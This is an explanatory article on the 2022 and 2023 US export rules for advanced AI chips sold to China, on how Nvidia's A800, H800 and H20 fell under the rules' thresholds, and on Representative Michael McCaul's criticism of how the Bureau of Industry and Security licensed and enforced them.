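# Michael McCaul on the 2022 and 2023 AI chip export rules and Nvidia's chips for China

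## What did the two rules control, and how did Nvidia's A800 and H800 escape the first?

In October 2022 and October 2023, President Joe Biden's administration restricted the sale to China of advanced chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Between those dates, the American chip designer Nvidia sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, chips it had built to fall just outside the first set of restrictions. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican in the House of Representatives, supported the restrictions and criticised the gaps in them. When the first rule came out, he was the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Roll Call's *US tightens controls on advanced chip exports to China*. He chaired the committee from January 2023 to January 2025. House rules give the committee jurisdiction over export controls,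 so it oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

### How an export control works

American companies can export most goods without a government licence. BIS classifies goods on the Commerce Control List by their technical characteristics, and a good's classification number and destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. In October 2022 BIS created the numbers 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them, so that sellers could not avoid the control by shipping the chips inside servers.

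Other controls apply to particular customers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that BIS regards as a risk to national security or foreign policy, and an exporter needs a licence to send them specified items. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this method, adding Chinese firms such as the telecoms company Huawei to the list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The 2022 and 2023 rules went further because they controlled types of chip for every buyer in China.

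How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the policy under which officials review applications. For advanced chips going to China, that policy is a presumption of denial, which means BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason for approval. In practice, this came close to a ban. Fortune (2024) reported that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, acknowledged in February 2024 that the government had not granted the company a licence to ship restricted products to China.

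BIS can also act before it publishes a rule, by telling a company in an "is-informed" letter that a particular product or customer now needs a licence. The chip controls started this way. On August 26, 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to send its A100 chip and the forthcoming H100 to China or Russia. According to the company's filing, reproduced in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022), the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched or exceeded the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip connection speed. Nvidia therefore knew the outline of the test six weeks before it appeared in a public rule.

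### The test of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the 2022 rule on October 7, and the part dealing with chips took effect on October 21. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens. BIS intended to limit China's ability to obtain the chips used for this work. A separate part of the rule restricted the tools China might use to make such chips itself.

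For the chips, BIS set two limits, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both of them.

One limit was on interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s), added up over all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding traffic to and from its working memory.

The other limit was on computing speed. Exporters had to multiply the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, and the threshold was 4,800. The formula included bit length because chips process short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, so a count of operations alone would depend on which precision the manufacturer chose to advertise. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

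Nvidia (2021) rates the A100, then its main data-centre chip, at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. At 8 bits the rate is 624 trillion, and multiplying 624 by 8 gives the same result. The datasheet also lists rates twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS told exporters to use the ordinary, or "dense", figure. The A100's link to other chips, called NVLink, runs at 600 GB/s. The A100 therefore exceeded the performance limit by 4 per cent and exactly met the limit on link speed.

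### How the two chips came in below it

A chip that reached only one of the two limits needed no licence. Nvidia could have made a slower processor, but it left the processor alone and slowed the link instead.

On November 7, 2022, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers a chip called the A800. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, found specifications on a Chinese distributor's website that listed a link speed of 400 GB/s, down from the A100's 600. Nvidia's datasheet for a workstation version also lists 400 GB/s. Computing speed did not change. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, the same as the A100, so the A800 has the same score of 4,992.

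Nvidia's spokesperson told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second point mattered because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden bandwidth, so a limit that a customer could lift with new software would not have been enough. Counting the chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the computer does not change the result. That connection carries 64 GB/s on an A100, and adding it to the A800's 400 GB/s gives 464 GB/s, still well below the rule's threshold of 600.

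The spokesperson also said that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Nvidia's fiscal third quarter ended in October, so production began no later than a few weeks after the rule, and possibly before it. Nvidia probably moved this quickly because of the August letter. It had a clear commercial motive, having warned that the restrictions put about $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk. Nvidia and the Commerce Department both declined to tell Lee whether they had discussed the chip.

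The H800, a version of the H100 made for China, followed in March 2023. The H100 was the A100's much faster successor, and Nvidia sells it in two main forms, a plug-in card with a 600 GB/s link and a module for dense servers with a 900 GB/s link. Lenovo lists the H800 card with a 400 GB/s link and a 16-bit speed of 1,513 trillion operations per second, the same speed as the H100 card. That is a sparse figure, which is halved under the rule to about 756 trillion, giving a score of roughly 12,100. The H800 was therefore at about two and a half times the limit for computing speed, but it needed no licence because it stayed under the limit for bandwidth. Nvidia also cut the card's speed on 64-bit numbers to 0.8 trillion operations per second, compared with 26 trillion for the H100 card. That matters for scientific simulation, which needs high precision, but hardly at all for training AI models.

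### What the slower link cost the buyer

The first rule tested bandwidth because large AI models need many chips working on one calculation. *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans* (Hetzner, 2023) cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as saying that chips with fast links are uniquely suited to networking in data centres that train and run such models. Each chip processes part of the data or holds part of the model, and at every step the chips must swap results before they can continue. If the links are slow, the chips spend more time waiting for those results, and their computing speed doesn't help while they wait.

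If swapping results over the link takes a fifth of each training step on a group of A100s, the swap takes 50 per cent longer on A800s, whose link is two-thirds as fast, and the whole step takes roughly 10 per cent longer. The slowdown is larger when communication takes up more of the time, and smaller when engineers arrange for the chips to calculate and transfer data at once. Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Lee that the change was a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. Even there, NVLink carries only part of the traffic. It joins up to 16 A100s within a server, while separate network equipment, which Nvidia did not have to alter, connects the servers.

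Work that fits on one chip ran as fast on the A800 as on the A100. The A800 kept the A100's calculating speed, and the module version also kept its 80 gigabytes of memory and read them at the same rate, about two terabytes per second. When BIS revised the rule a year later, it wrote that it had learned of chips outside the first controls that "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability".

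### The revision of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the 2023 rule on October 17. It was still meant to keep China from using advanced computing for its military, but officials now put more weight on the most capable AI models. They warned in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that such models could improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and support unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and cyber attacks. They also said they wanted to prevent "technical workarounds".

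To that end, BIS removed interconnect bandwidth from the thresholds. (BIS told one commenter that it was keeping the bandwidth measure, but the new thresholds in the same document omit it.) BIS kept the measure of computing speed, now called total processing performance, which is still trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length. It added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It then sorted chips into two tiers.

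| Tier | A chip falls in it if it has | For sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | total processing performance of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial for data-centre chips |
| Lower | total processing performance from 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Exporter may notify BIS and ship if the government does not object within 25 days |

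The density limit keeps designers from evading a limit on speed by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. If a designer divided an 800-square-millimetre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 into three, each smaller chip would score only 1,600, far below the main limit, and a customer could buy three times as many to get the same computing power. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.0, and it would fall in the upper tier with the original chip. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, provided they score below 4,800.

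The 2023 rule no longer tested bandwidth, so the A800's score of 4,992 and the H800's of roughly 12,100 were enough for the rule to cover them, regardless of density. Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that the rule covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and several other products, including its RTX 4090 gaming card. After reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, BIS also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies elsewhere with a parent headquartered in China.

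The rule was due to take effect on November 17, 2023. On October 23, however, the government told Nvidia that the controls applied immediately to its data-centre products with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The earlier date mattered to Chinese buyers because Nvidia had been trying to deliver some orders scheduled for 2024 before the November deadline, according to Fortune (2023), which cited the Wall Street Journal. The notice came a year and two days after the first chip controls took effect. Nvidia could sell the A800 without a licence for nearly all of that time, and the H800 for about seven months of it.

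### The H20

In November 2023, within weeks of the second rule restricting the A800 and H800, Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20, the most important of them, was a modified H100 with fewer processing cores. It is commonly reported to perform about 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and to have an area of roughly 814 square millimetres. Its total processing performance is then 148 × 16 = 2,368, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

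With those numbers, the H20 falls outside the new rule. Its score of 2,368 is less than half of 4,800. Because the score is above 1,600, density also matters, but the H20's density of 2.9 is below both the 5.92 and 3.2 thresholds. The remaining threshold covers chips of that density with scores of 2,400 or more, and the H20 is 32 points short. If it performed 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148, it would have been in the lower tier, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before shipping it.

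| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Total processing performance | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Licence for China under the October 2022 rule? | Under the October 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 card | about 756 | about 12,100 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 card | about 756 | about 12,100 | 400 | No | Yes |
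| H20 | about 148 | about 2,368 | no longer tested | No | No |

The A800 had kept all of the A100's computing speed, but the H20 has only about a fifth of the H100's. The new thresholds did not limit memory, and Nvidia made the H20 strong in that respect. The Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for memory bandwidth and for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until the second Trump administration began requiring one in 2025.

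## What did McCaul say was wrong with the rules?

McCaul welcomed the October 2022 rule on the day BIS announced it, calling the new controls "a step in the right direction and a long time coming", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Applauds New Export Control Rules for China, Calls for Transparency*. He was worried about licensing and did not discuss the two limits that BIS had set for chips. He said the controls would strike at the Chinese Communist Party's central aims if BIS enforced them strictly, but lax licensing would undermine the controls. He also expected BIS to show Congress how it was deciding license applications, as Alan Estevez, the official in charge of the agency, had promised under oath.

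McCaul had grounds for calling the rule late. In April 2021 the Washington Post reported that China was building advanced weapons with American chip technology. BIS then put Tianjin Phytium, a Chinese supercomputing firm linked to weapons programmes, on the Entity List, but did not control the chips themselves for another year and a half. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) cited this history in its report on McCaul's 90-day review of BIS as evidence that the agency generally acts only after a crisis.

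In early November 2022, McCaul wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo that the rules appeared to address "long-standing gaps" in export controls, but he warned that such rules are "only as strong as their licensing policy" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2022). He asked for every is-informed letter about the new requirements, including those for high-end graphics processors, and asked why some firms had received letters, exemptions or grace periods when others had not. McCaul named no American chip company, but Export Compliance Daily (2022) wrote on November 3 that Nvidia had received an is-informed letter and that its competitor AMD reportedly had too. Nvidia did not confirm that the A800 existed until four days later, so McCaul probably did not have that chip in mind.

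### The dispute of July 2023

By the following summer Nvidia was selling both the A800 and the H800 in China, and officials were considering a limit on computing speed alone, which would cover both chips. Nellis reported in *U.S. lawmakers urge Biden administration to tighten AI chip export rules* (2023) that the chief executives of Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm travelled to Washington to discuss China policy with the administration.

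On July 18, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023), McCaul said he supported the October 2022 controls but called it "vital" to update them, because China could use the latest AI for military purposes or to violate human rights. "The White House must put national security ahead of commercial interests," he added. He did not say which threshold he wanted BIS to change.

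The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, argued for leaving the rules alone. WTTL, a trade newsletter, quoted its objection to repeated restrictions that were "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral". It said these could make American firms less competitive, disrupt supply chains, unsettle markets and provoke further Chinese retaliation. The concern about unilateral controls is that Chinese customers can turn to non-American suppliers, and American firms then lose revenue that would have paid for their next designs. Nvidia had told Reuters in June that restricting its AI chips would cause "a permanent loss of opportunities for the U.S. industry".

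The association stressed that China is the largest commercial market for commodity semiconductors, but the rule's chip limits covered a narrow class of advanced processors, and most commodity chips fell far below them. The association's point about lost revenue was stronger. McCaul did not dispute it in his July statement, but he ranked security higher.

His committee's staff made a fuller case that December in the 90-day review. They argued that the United States could not rely on innovating faster than China, because China subsidises its industries heavily and acquires foreign technology by theft and pressure. They added that refusing licences would have a small economic cost, since licensed exports of controlled goods to China came to only $1.5 billion in 2021. That figure leaves out AI chips, which needed no licence for China that year. In 2022 Nvidia described $400 million of quarterly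 sales as at risk, which alone would come to $1.6 billion over a year.

During the July dispute, two other members of Congress had made a more technical demand in a letter that McCaul did not sign. On July 28, Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to Raimondo that Chinese firms had "identified workarounds". They said the 600 GB/s limit on interconnect bandwidth "should be lowered sufficiently to prevent clever engineering that bypasses the regulations", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Urge Commerce to Tighten China Chip Controls*. They also wanted BIS to deal with Chinese companies that rented computing power from cloud providers instead of buying chips.

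Nellis described the two men's proposal as stricter than the speed-only limit that officials were considering. That is true only if the two men wanted BIS to restrict chips that reached either limit, not only those that reached both. If BIS had kept the existing test and lowered the bandwidth limit to 400 GB/s, the rule would have covered the A800, but Nvidia could have slowed the link again. BIS removed that option in October by dropping the bandwidth test.

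McCaul joined Gallagher and others in a letter to Raimondo before her trip to China that summer. Bloomberg had reported that she might agree to a working group with the Chinese government on export controls. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the signatories urged her to state publicly that the controls were non-negotiable and that China should expect more of them.

### The letter of October 6, 2023

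On August 29, 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Both companies were on the Entity List. McCaul and Gallagher responded on October 6 with their harshest criticism of BIS, in a letter to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser. *US lawmakers press White House for tougher enforcement of China chip rules* (Nellis, 2023) described the letter as a call to close loopholes and enforce the rules more firmly.

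McCaul and Gallagher bypassed the Commerce Department in their letter because they thought it was not carrying out White House policy. They agreed with Sullivan, who had called export controls a "strategic asset" the year before, and blamed the officials who write the policies, decide on licences and identify sensitive technology rather than the controls themselves. They accused BIS of paying more attention to the companies it regulates than to Congress, and of understanding neither China's goals nor the technology (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).

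Their main evidence was a history of concessions to SMIC:

- **2007:** BIS made SMIC a "validated end-user", a status that lets a foreign company receive specified controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment.
- **2015:** BIS lifted controls on some chipmaking tools, including lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon.
- **2020:** BIS put SMIC on the Entity List but, in the two men's words, with a "loophole-riddled" licensing policy. The presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and many tools for such chips can also make older ones.

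These decisions date from the administrations of George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, so the complaint was about BIS as an institution more than about Biden's appointees. McCaul and Gallagher also left out some of the reasons for the 2015 decision. The notices that the 90-day review cites for that decision show that BIS was partly carrying out changes agreed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates export controls. BIS had also assessed whether China could get comparable etching machines without American suppliers. If it could, the control was costing American firms sales without keeping the machines from China.

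Although none of the three decisions concerned the sale of finished AI chips, SMIC mattered to the chip rules because a chip made in China needs no American export licence, however fast it is. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*, McCaul cited industry experts who thought SMIC might soon produce more than a million of Huawei's Ascend AI processors.

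McCaul and Gallagher called for immediate action. They wanted BIS to update and finalise the October 2022 rule to "cut off and limit workarounds" for exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. They wanted the government to impose full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei, cutting them off from American technology and the American financial system. They also wanted BIS to require licences for cloud computing services, so that Chinese firms could not rent chips they were barred from buying.

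McCaul and Gallagher's remaining demand was that BIS stop making exceptions to its policy on the Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose use of American goods BIS has been unable to check. The policy was to move a company to the stricter Entity List if a check did not take place within 60 days. On August 22, however, BIS had taken 27 entities off the Unverified List altogether. McCaul and Gallagher wrote that these had spent an average of 728 days on it and that several supplied the Chinese military.

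They also put three questions to Sullivan and asked for answers within two weeks. They asked whether any department had formally opposed the October 2022 rule in senior White House meetings, and whether any member of the committee that decides on Entity List additions had formally raised concerns about the licensing policy for SMIC. The third question was about Raimondo, who had told Congress in September that there was "no evidence" SMIC could make its new chips at scale, and in October called SMIC's and Huawei's capabilities "deeply disturbing". McCaul and Gallagher asked for a classified briefing on the intelligence that had changed her mind. She may not have changed her mind, since SMIC's ability to make the chips could be disturbing even if it couldn't yet make them at scale.

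The next day Gallagher went further on his own, saying that BIS had "repeatedly refused to enforce this rule", according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Chairman Gallagher Calls for Export Controls* (2023). In the joint letter, he and McCaul had accused the agency of a "failure to update and enforce" the rule.

### Was SMIC ahead of American chipmakers?

McCaul and Gallagher also told Sullivan that BIS's "lack of resolve" had left SMIC more advanced than any foundry then based in the United States. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number generally means smaller, more densely packed transistors. SMIC had made Huawei's phone processor at 7 nm.

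A foundry is a factory or company that makes chips to other firms' designs. The claim was right about companies that do only this. GlobalFoundries, the largest American company of this kind, had abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018 and offered nothing finer than 12 nm. The claim also held for the foreign-owned plants. Samsung's factory in Texas made chips at about 14 nm, and the Arizona plant of the Taiwanese company TSMC had not yet started production.

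SMIC had passed the American contract manufacturers but not Intel, the leading American chipmaker, so the claim was wrong if it included Intel. Intel mostly makes chips of its own design, but it had been seeking outside customers since 2021. By October 2023, it had been making processors in the United States for about two years on its Intel 7 process, which packs transistors about as densely as other companies' 7 nm processes. A week before the letter, it also announced volume production of a finer process, Intel 4, in Ireland. Two months after the letter, McCaul's own committee staff contradicted the broader claim when they wrote in the 90-day review that only TSMC, Intel and Samsung had been capable of 7 nm before SMIC.

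### The new rule

BIS announced the October 2023 rule 11 days after the letter. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement on Commerce's Updated Rules on AI Chip Exports* (2023), McCaul said the changes "move the ball forward" in denying China's leader, Xi Jinping, chips that could strengthen weapons and state surveillance. He added that "continued vigilance" was now needed to "prevent circumvention and limit workarounds".

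The new rule met much of the letter's demand for an update. It covered the A800 and H800, and BIS revised the controls on chipmaking tools at the same time. But McCaul and Gallagher did not get the final rules they had also asked for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, reports in *Export Controls* (2024) that BIS issued the 2022 rule and both 2023 rules as "interim final" rules. The interim status made little difference to exporters, because BIS can enforce an interim final rule before the public comment period ends. BIS told GAO that it chose this form partly to give buyers less time to stockpile chips.

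The letter probably did not cause the rule. Officials had been considering a speed-only limit since at least June, and in late July Export Compliance Daily expected BIS to finalise its update in the coming months. The eleven days between the letter and the rule were hardly enough to draft such a long, technical regulation and clear it with other departments. Pressure from Congress over the whole year may have helped the officials who wanted a broader rule, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

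### Did McCaul name Nvidia's chips?

McCaul did not name the A800 or H800 in any of these statements and letters, and neither chip appears in the report of his 90-day review. The report mentions Nvidia once, in a passage criticising BIS for failing to stop a Chinese state institute from importing Intel and Nvidia chips for the country's top nuclear-weapons laboratory. The committee's staff did describe a loophole for advanced chips, but it concerned two Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, iFlytek and SenseTime, which were reportedly renting access to the chips and buying them through subsidiaries.

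At a hearing in February 2023, McCaul questioned Estevez about licences for companies on the Entity List, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *House Foreign Affairs Committee Spars Over China Export Controls*. At another in March 2024, he asked whether SMIC had broken the rules by making 7 nm chips. Estevez replied "Potentially, yes", and McCaul said he thought it had, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China's SMIC Potentially Violated US Export Controls, BIS Leader Says* (2024). Neither report quotes McCaul on Nvidia's chips, but both quote only parts of the hearings, so he may have mentioned them at another point.

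The context suggests that McCaul was probably thinking partly of the A800 and H800 when he demanded an end to workarounds for "advanced semiconductor" exports in October 2023. They were the best-known examples, and Gallagher, who signed the letter with him, had complained of "clever engineering" in July. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025) reports that Gregory Allen, an AI policy expert, made the criticism explicitly that year, when he told a House subcommittee that the government had failed to anticipate the H800 and had given China time to buy it in large numbers.

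McCaul was still avoiding product names in January 2026, after the second Trump administration had approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. "You cannot sell military-grade AI technology to China," he said, according to BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. By December 2026 he was attacking Nvidia by name, calling its sales of AI chips to China "borderline treason and espionage", according to KPRC AM 950's *McCaul Calls Chip Sales To China Borderline Treason* (2026). He also said on television that he had privately warned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about its advanced AI chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Republicans Press for Answers on China, Nvidia and National Security* (2026). By then he was talking about export licences granted under Trump and chips diverted to China, not about the A800 and H800.

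## Why did he think enforcement was failing, and what did he want done?

On October 3, 2022, four days before BIS announced the first chip rule, McCaul told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that he would begin a 90-day review of the agency if he became committee chairman. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Calls for 90-Day Review*, he said BIS had never had real oversight and denied less than 1 per cent of licence applications, and that the United States was "aiding and abetting the Chinese war machine". He also wanted to study whether another agency should run export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* (2022).

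McCaul reasoned that a control adds paperwork and changes little else if officials nearly always grant licences, so he judged BIS mainly by its licensing records. That makes sense for goods that need a licence, but the A800 and H800 did not need one.

### The request for records

On November 1, 2022, McCaul wrote to Raimondo asking for records on the new rule. He wanted the is-informed letters and details of every licence application, including the product, the Chinese customer, the value and the decision. He also asked how the departments of Defense, State and Energy, which review applications alongside BIS, had voted on each one. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2022), he set a deadline of November 15 and asked for updates every 30 days.

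Several questions were about unequal treatment. McCaul asked how BIS chose which companies received is-informed letters, and whether a product had to be on sale in China already to prompt one. When he asked why some firms had exemptions and grace periods, he probably had Nvidia in mind. The company had disclosed on September 1 that the government would let it continue developing the H100 and fill orders for the A100 and H100 through its Hong Kong facility for another year. McCaul also asked which American operations in China helped develop, make or refurbish high-end graphics processors. He wanted monthly records of end-use checks, in which American officials visit a buyer to see how it uses the goods, and of each visit that the Chinese government had prevented.

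McCaul relied on section 1761 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS normally has to keep licence applications confidential, but this section requires it to show them to the chair or ranking member of the responsible committee on request. This let McCaul demand the records while his party was still in the minority.

On January 13, McCaul (2023) wrote to Raimondo that BIS had sent him only two pages of explanation and 13 is-informed letters on November 22, and nothing since. The November material included no licence decisions under the new rule, but the chip controls had been in force for only a month and there may have been few decisions to send. BIS had less excuse for its delay on an older request. In November 2020 McCaul had asked for data on all Chinese companies on the Entity List, and six months later BIS sent figures for just two, Huawei and SMIC. In the January letter he repeated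 six requests and threatened to use the committee's compulsory powers, which normally means a subpoena. On January 31 BIS delivered a second set of data, covering the first three months of 2022.

### What the licence figures show

The first set of licence figures covers November 2020 to April 2021, when BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for sales to Huawei and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for sales to SMIC (Deccan Herald, *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*). *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (Freifeld, 2023) reported the second set, which McCaul released in full in March 2023. BIS later compiled a six-year series at the committee's request and published it in July 2024 in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*.

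| Applications | Approved | Denied, revoked or returned | Share approved | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, November 2020 to April 2021 | 113 | 50 | 69% | $61 billion |
| SMIC, November 2020 to April 2021 | 188 | about 20 | about 90% | $42 billion |
| All listed Chinese entities, January to March 2022 | 192 | 50 | 79% | $23 billion |
| All listed Chinese entities, 2018 to 2023 | 2,641 | 1,293 | 67% | $335 billion |

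McCaul's "less than 1 per cent" comes from the first two rows. BIS denied three of roughly 370 applications, two for Huawei and one for SMIC. The figure is correct for those companies in those months, but at the Atlantic Council McCaul spoke as if it described all of the agency's licensing. It also leaves out the 48 Huawei applications that BIS returned without action, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). Including those and the two denials, nearly a third of the Huawei applications ended without a licence.

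A returned application is not always a refusal. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023), the applicant may have withdrawn it or left out documents, or the goods may have qualified for an exception, in which case the exporter can ship them. The true refusal rate for Huawei was therefore between 1 and 31 per cent.

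In early 2022 BIS denied 19 of 242 applications, or 8 per cent, and returned 31. McCaul called the $23 billion in approvals "absolutely astounding" in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* (2023). But that figure is based on exporters' advance estimates of how much they might sell over the life of a licence, usually four years, rather than on actual sales. Commerce said in 2021 that exporters used only about half of all licences. McCaul blurred the distinction between approvals and sales when he told Defense News that "$60 billion went into Huawei".

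Approvals far exceed shipments in other figures too. BIS approved $222 billion of licences involving listed Chinese entities in 2021, but percentages in McCaul's review imply that all American exports to China that year came to roughly $150 billion. McCaul noted the same mismatch in written questions to Estevez after a July 2022 hearing, and suggested that multi-year licences or goods shipped from third countries might explain it.

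Foreign goods do explain a large part. In August 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement for Huawei to many products made abroad with American technology or equipment. BIS says that approvals since then have included office furniture, exercise equipment and touchpad sensors. By its count, it denied, revoked or returned applications worth $545 billion between 2018 and 2023 and approved $335 billion. That comparison deserves the same caution as McCaul's totals, because the $545 billion also consists of exporters' estimates and BIS does not separate denials from returns.

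Both of McCaul's data sets also predate the October 2022 rule. They cover sales to named companies under policies from 2019 and 2020, and cannot show how BIS treated applications to sell advanced chips. Nvidia still had no licence for its restricted chips by February 2024, so the lax licensing McCaul feared did not happen for those chips in the rule's first 16 months.

### Commerce's reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security sent a written defence with the 2022 figures, *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). It said that exporters know the licensing policy for each listed company and mostly apply when they expect approval. It also said that a listed company may be only an intermediary that never keeps the goods, and that the licences were mainly for low-technology items and others that posed no significant security concern.

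Freifeld's figures cast some doubt on the last point. Of the 192 licences approved in early 2022, 115, or 60 per cent, included technology on the Commerce Control List. BIS's defence therefore depends on its judgement that this technology was safe to export to these buyers. Outsiders can't test that judgement because the applications are confidential.

According to the Coalition for a Prosperous America, Estevez told McCaul at a February 2023 hearing that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo" and that Huawei and SMIC were subject to specific rules. The first Trump administration wrote those rules, and the Biden administration kept them. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Estevez also said the administration had listed 160 Chinese companies and was assessing licences for Huawei and SMIC.

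The Commerce Department's inspector general examined 76 of the 17,801 China licences that BIS approved in the five years to September 2022 and found none that broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. If the sample was random, the share of improper approvals overall could be as high as about 4 per cent, or 700 licences. But even a perfect record would not have satisfied McCaul, because he objected to the policies that officials were following. He said that Estevez had the authority to change them.

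### The 90-day review

McCaul published his review on December 7, 2023, about ten months after he began it. He concluded that BIS too often put companies' commercial interests ahead of national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that in 2020, nearly 98 per cent of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List needed no licence. BIS refused 2 per cent of licence applications to send software or technology.

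Many of these figures come from Stephen Coonen, a former Pentagon official who reviewed export licences and later became a critic of BIS. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* notes that the review draws extensively on his work. The review repeats the $60 billion, $40 billion and $23 billion totals without the explanations BIS had given nine months earlier.

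The committee staff's report contains little about the October 2022 rule. The staff wrote that graphics processors had been free of controls before the rule, and cited this as proof that BIS wrongly treats some sensitive goods as harmless. They gave no figures for licences under the rule, although McCaul had asked for them in November 2022. They also criticised is-informed letters, saying that a letter gives the appearance of action when BIS is likely to approve the licence it requires. But the letter Nvidia received in August 2022 did block its best chips.

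The review's main remedy was a "policy of denial" for exports to China of anything BIS controls for national security reasons. For companies on the Entity List, it proposed a presumption of denial covering all goods, defined so that BIS would refuse in essentially every case. These changes would have affected a great deal of trade but very little of Nvidia's. BIS controls advanced AI chips for "regional stability", so a policy limited to national security items would not literally have covered them, and they already faced a presumption of denial.

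BIS argues against such blanket refusals by saying that Chinese buyers can turn to foreign suppliers, and the Semiconductor Industry Association makes much the same argument. McCaul had challenged it in his July 2022 questions, writing that foreign products are often of lower quality and that a foreign government might agree to block the sale if Washington asked. The review therefore recommended more agreements like the one on chipmaking tools that the United States reached with Japan and the Netherlands in January 2023.

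McCaul also wanted other departments to have more say over licences. When Commerce, Defense, State and Energy disagree about a licence, the case goes to an Operating Committee, chaired by a BIS official. The chair normally decides alone, and a department that objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes. The review recommended deciding by majority vote in the Operating Committee as well.

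Its own numbers suggest this would have changed few decisions directly. In fiscal years 2017 to 2019, departments took 1,042 cases to the Operating Committee, and the chair went against the majority in 60 of them. BIS handles tens of thousands of applications a year. The change might have had a larger effect on cases that never reached the committee, if officials in other departments had stopped objecting because they expected to lose.

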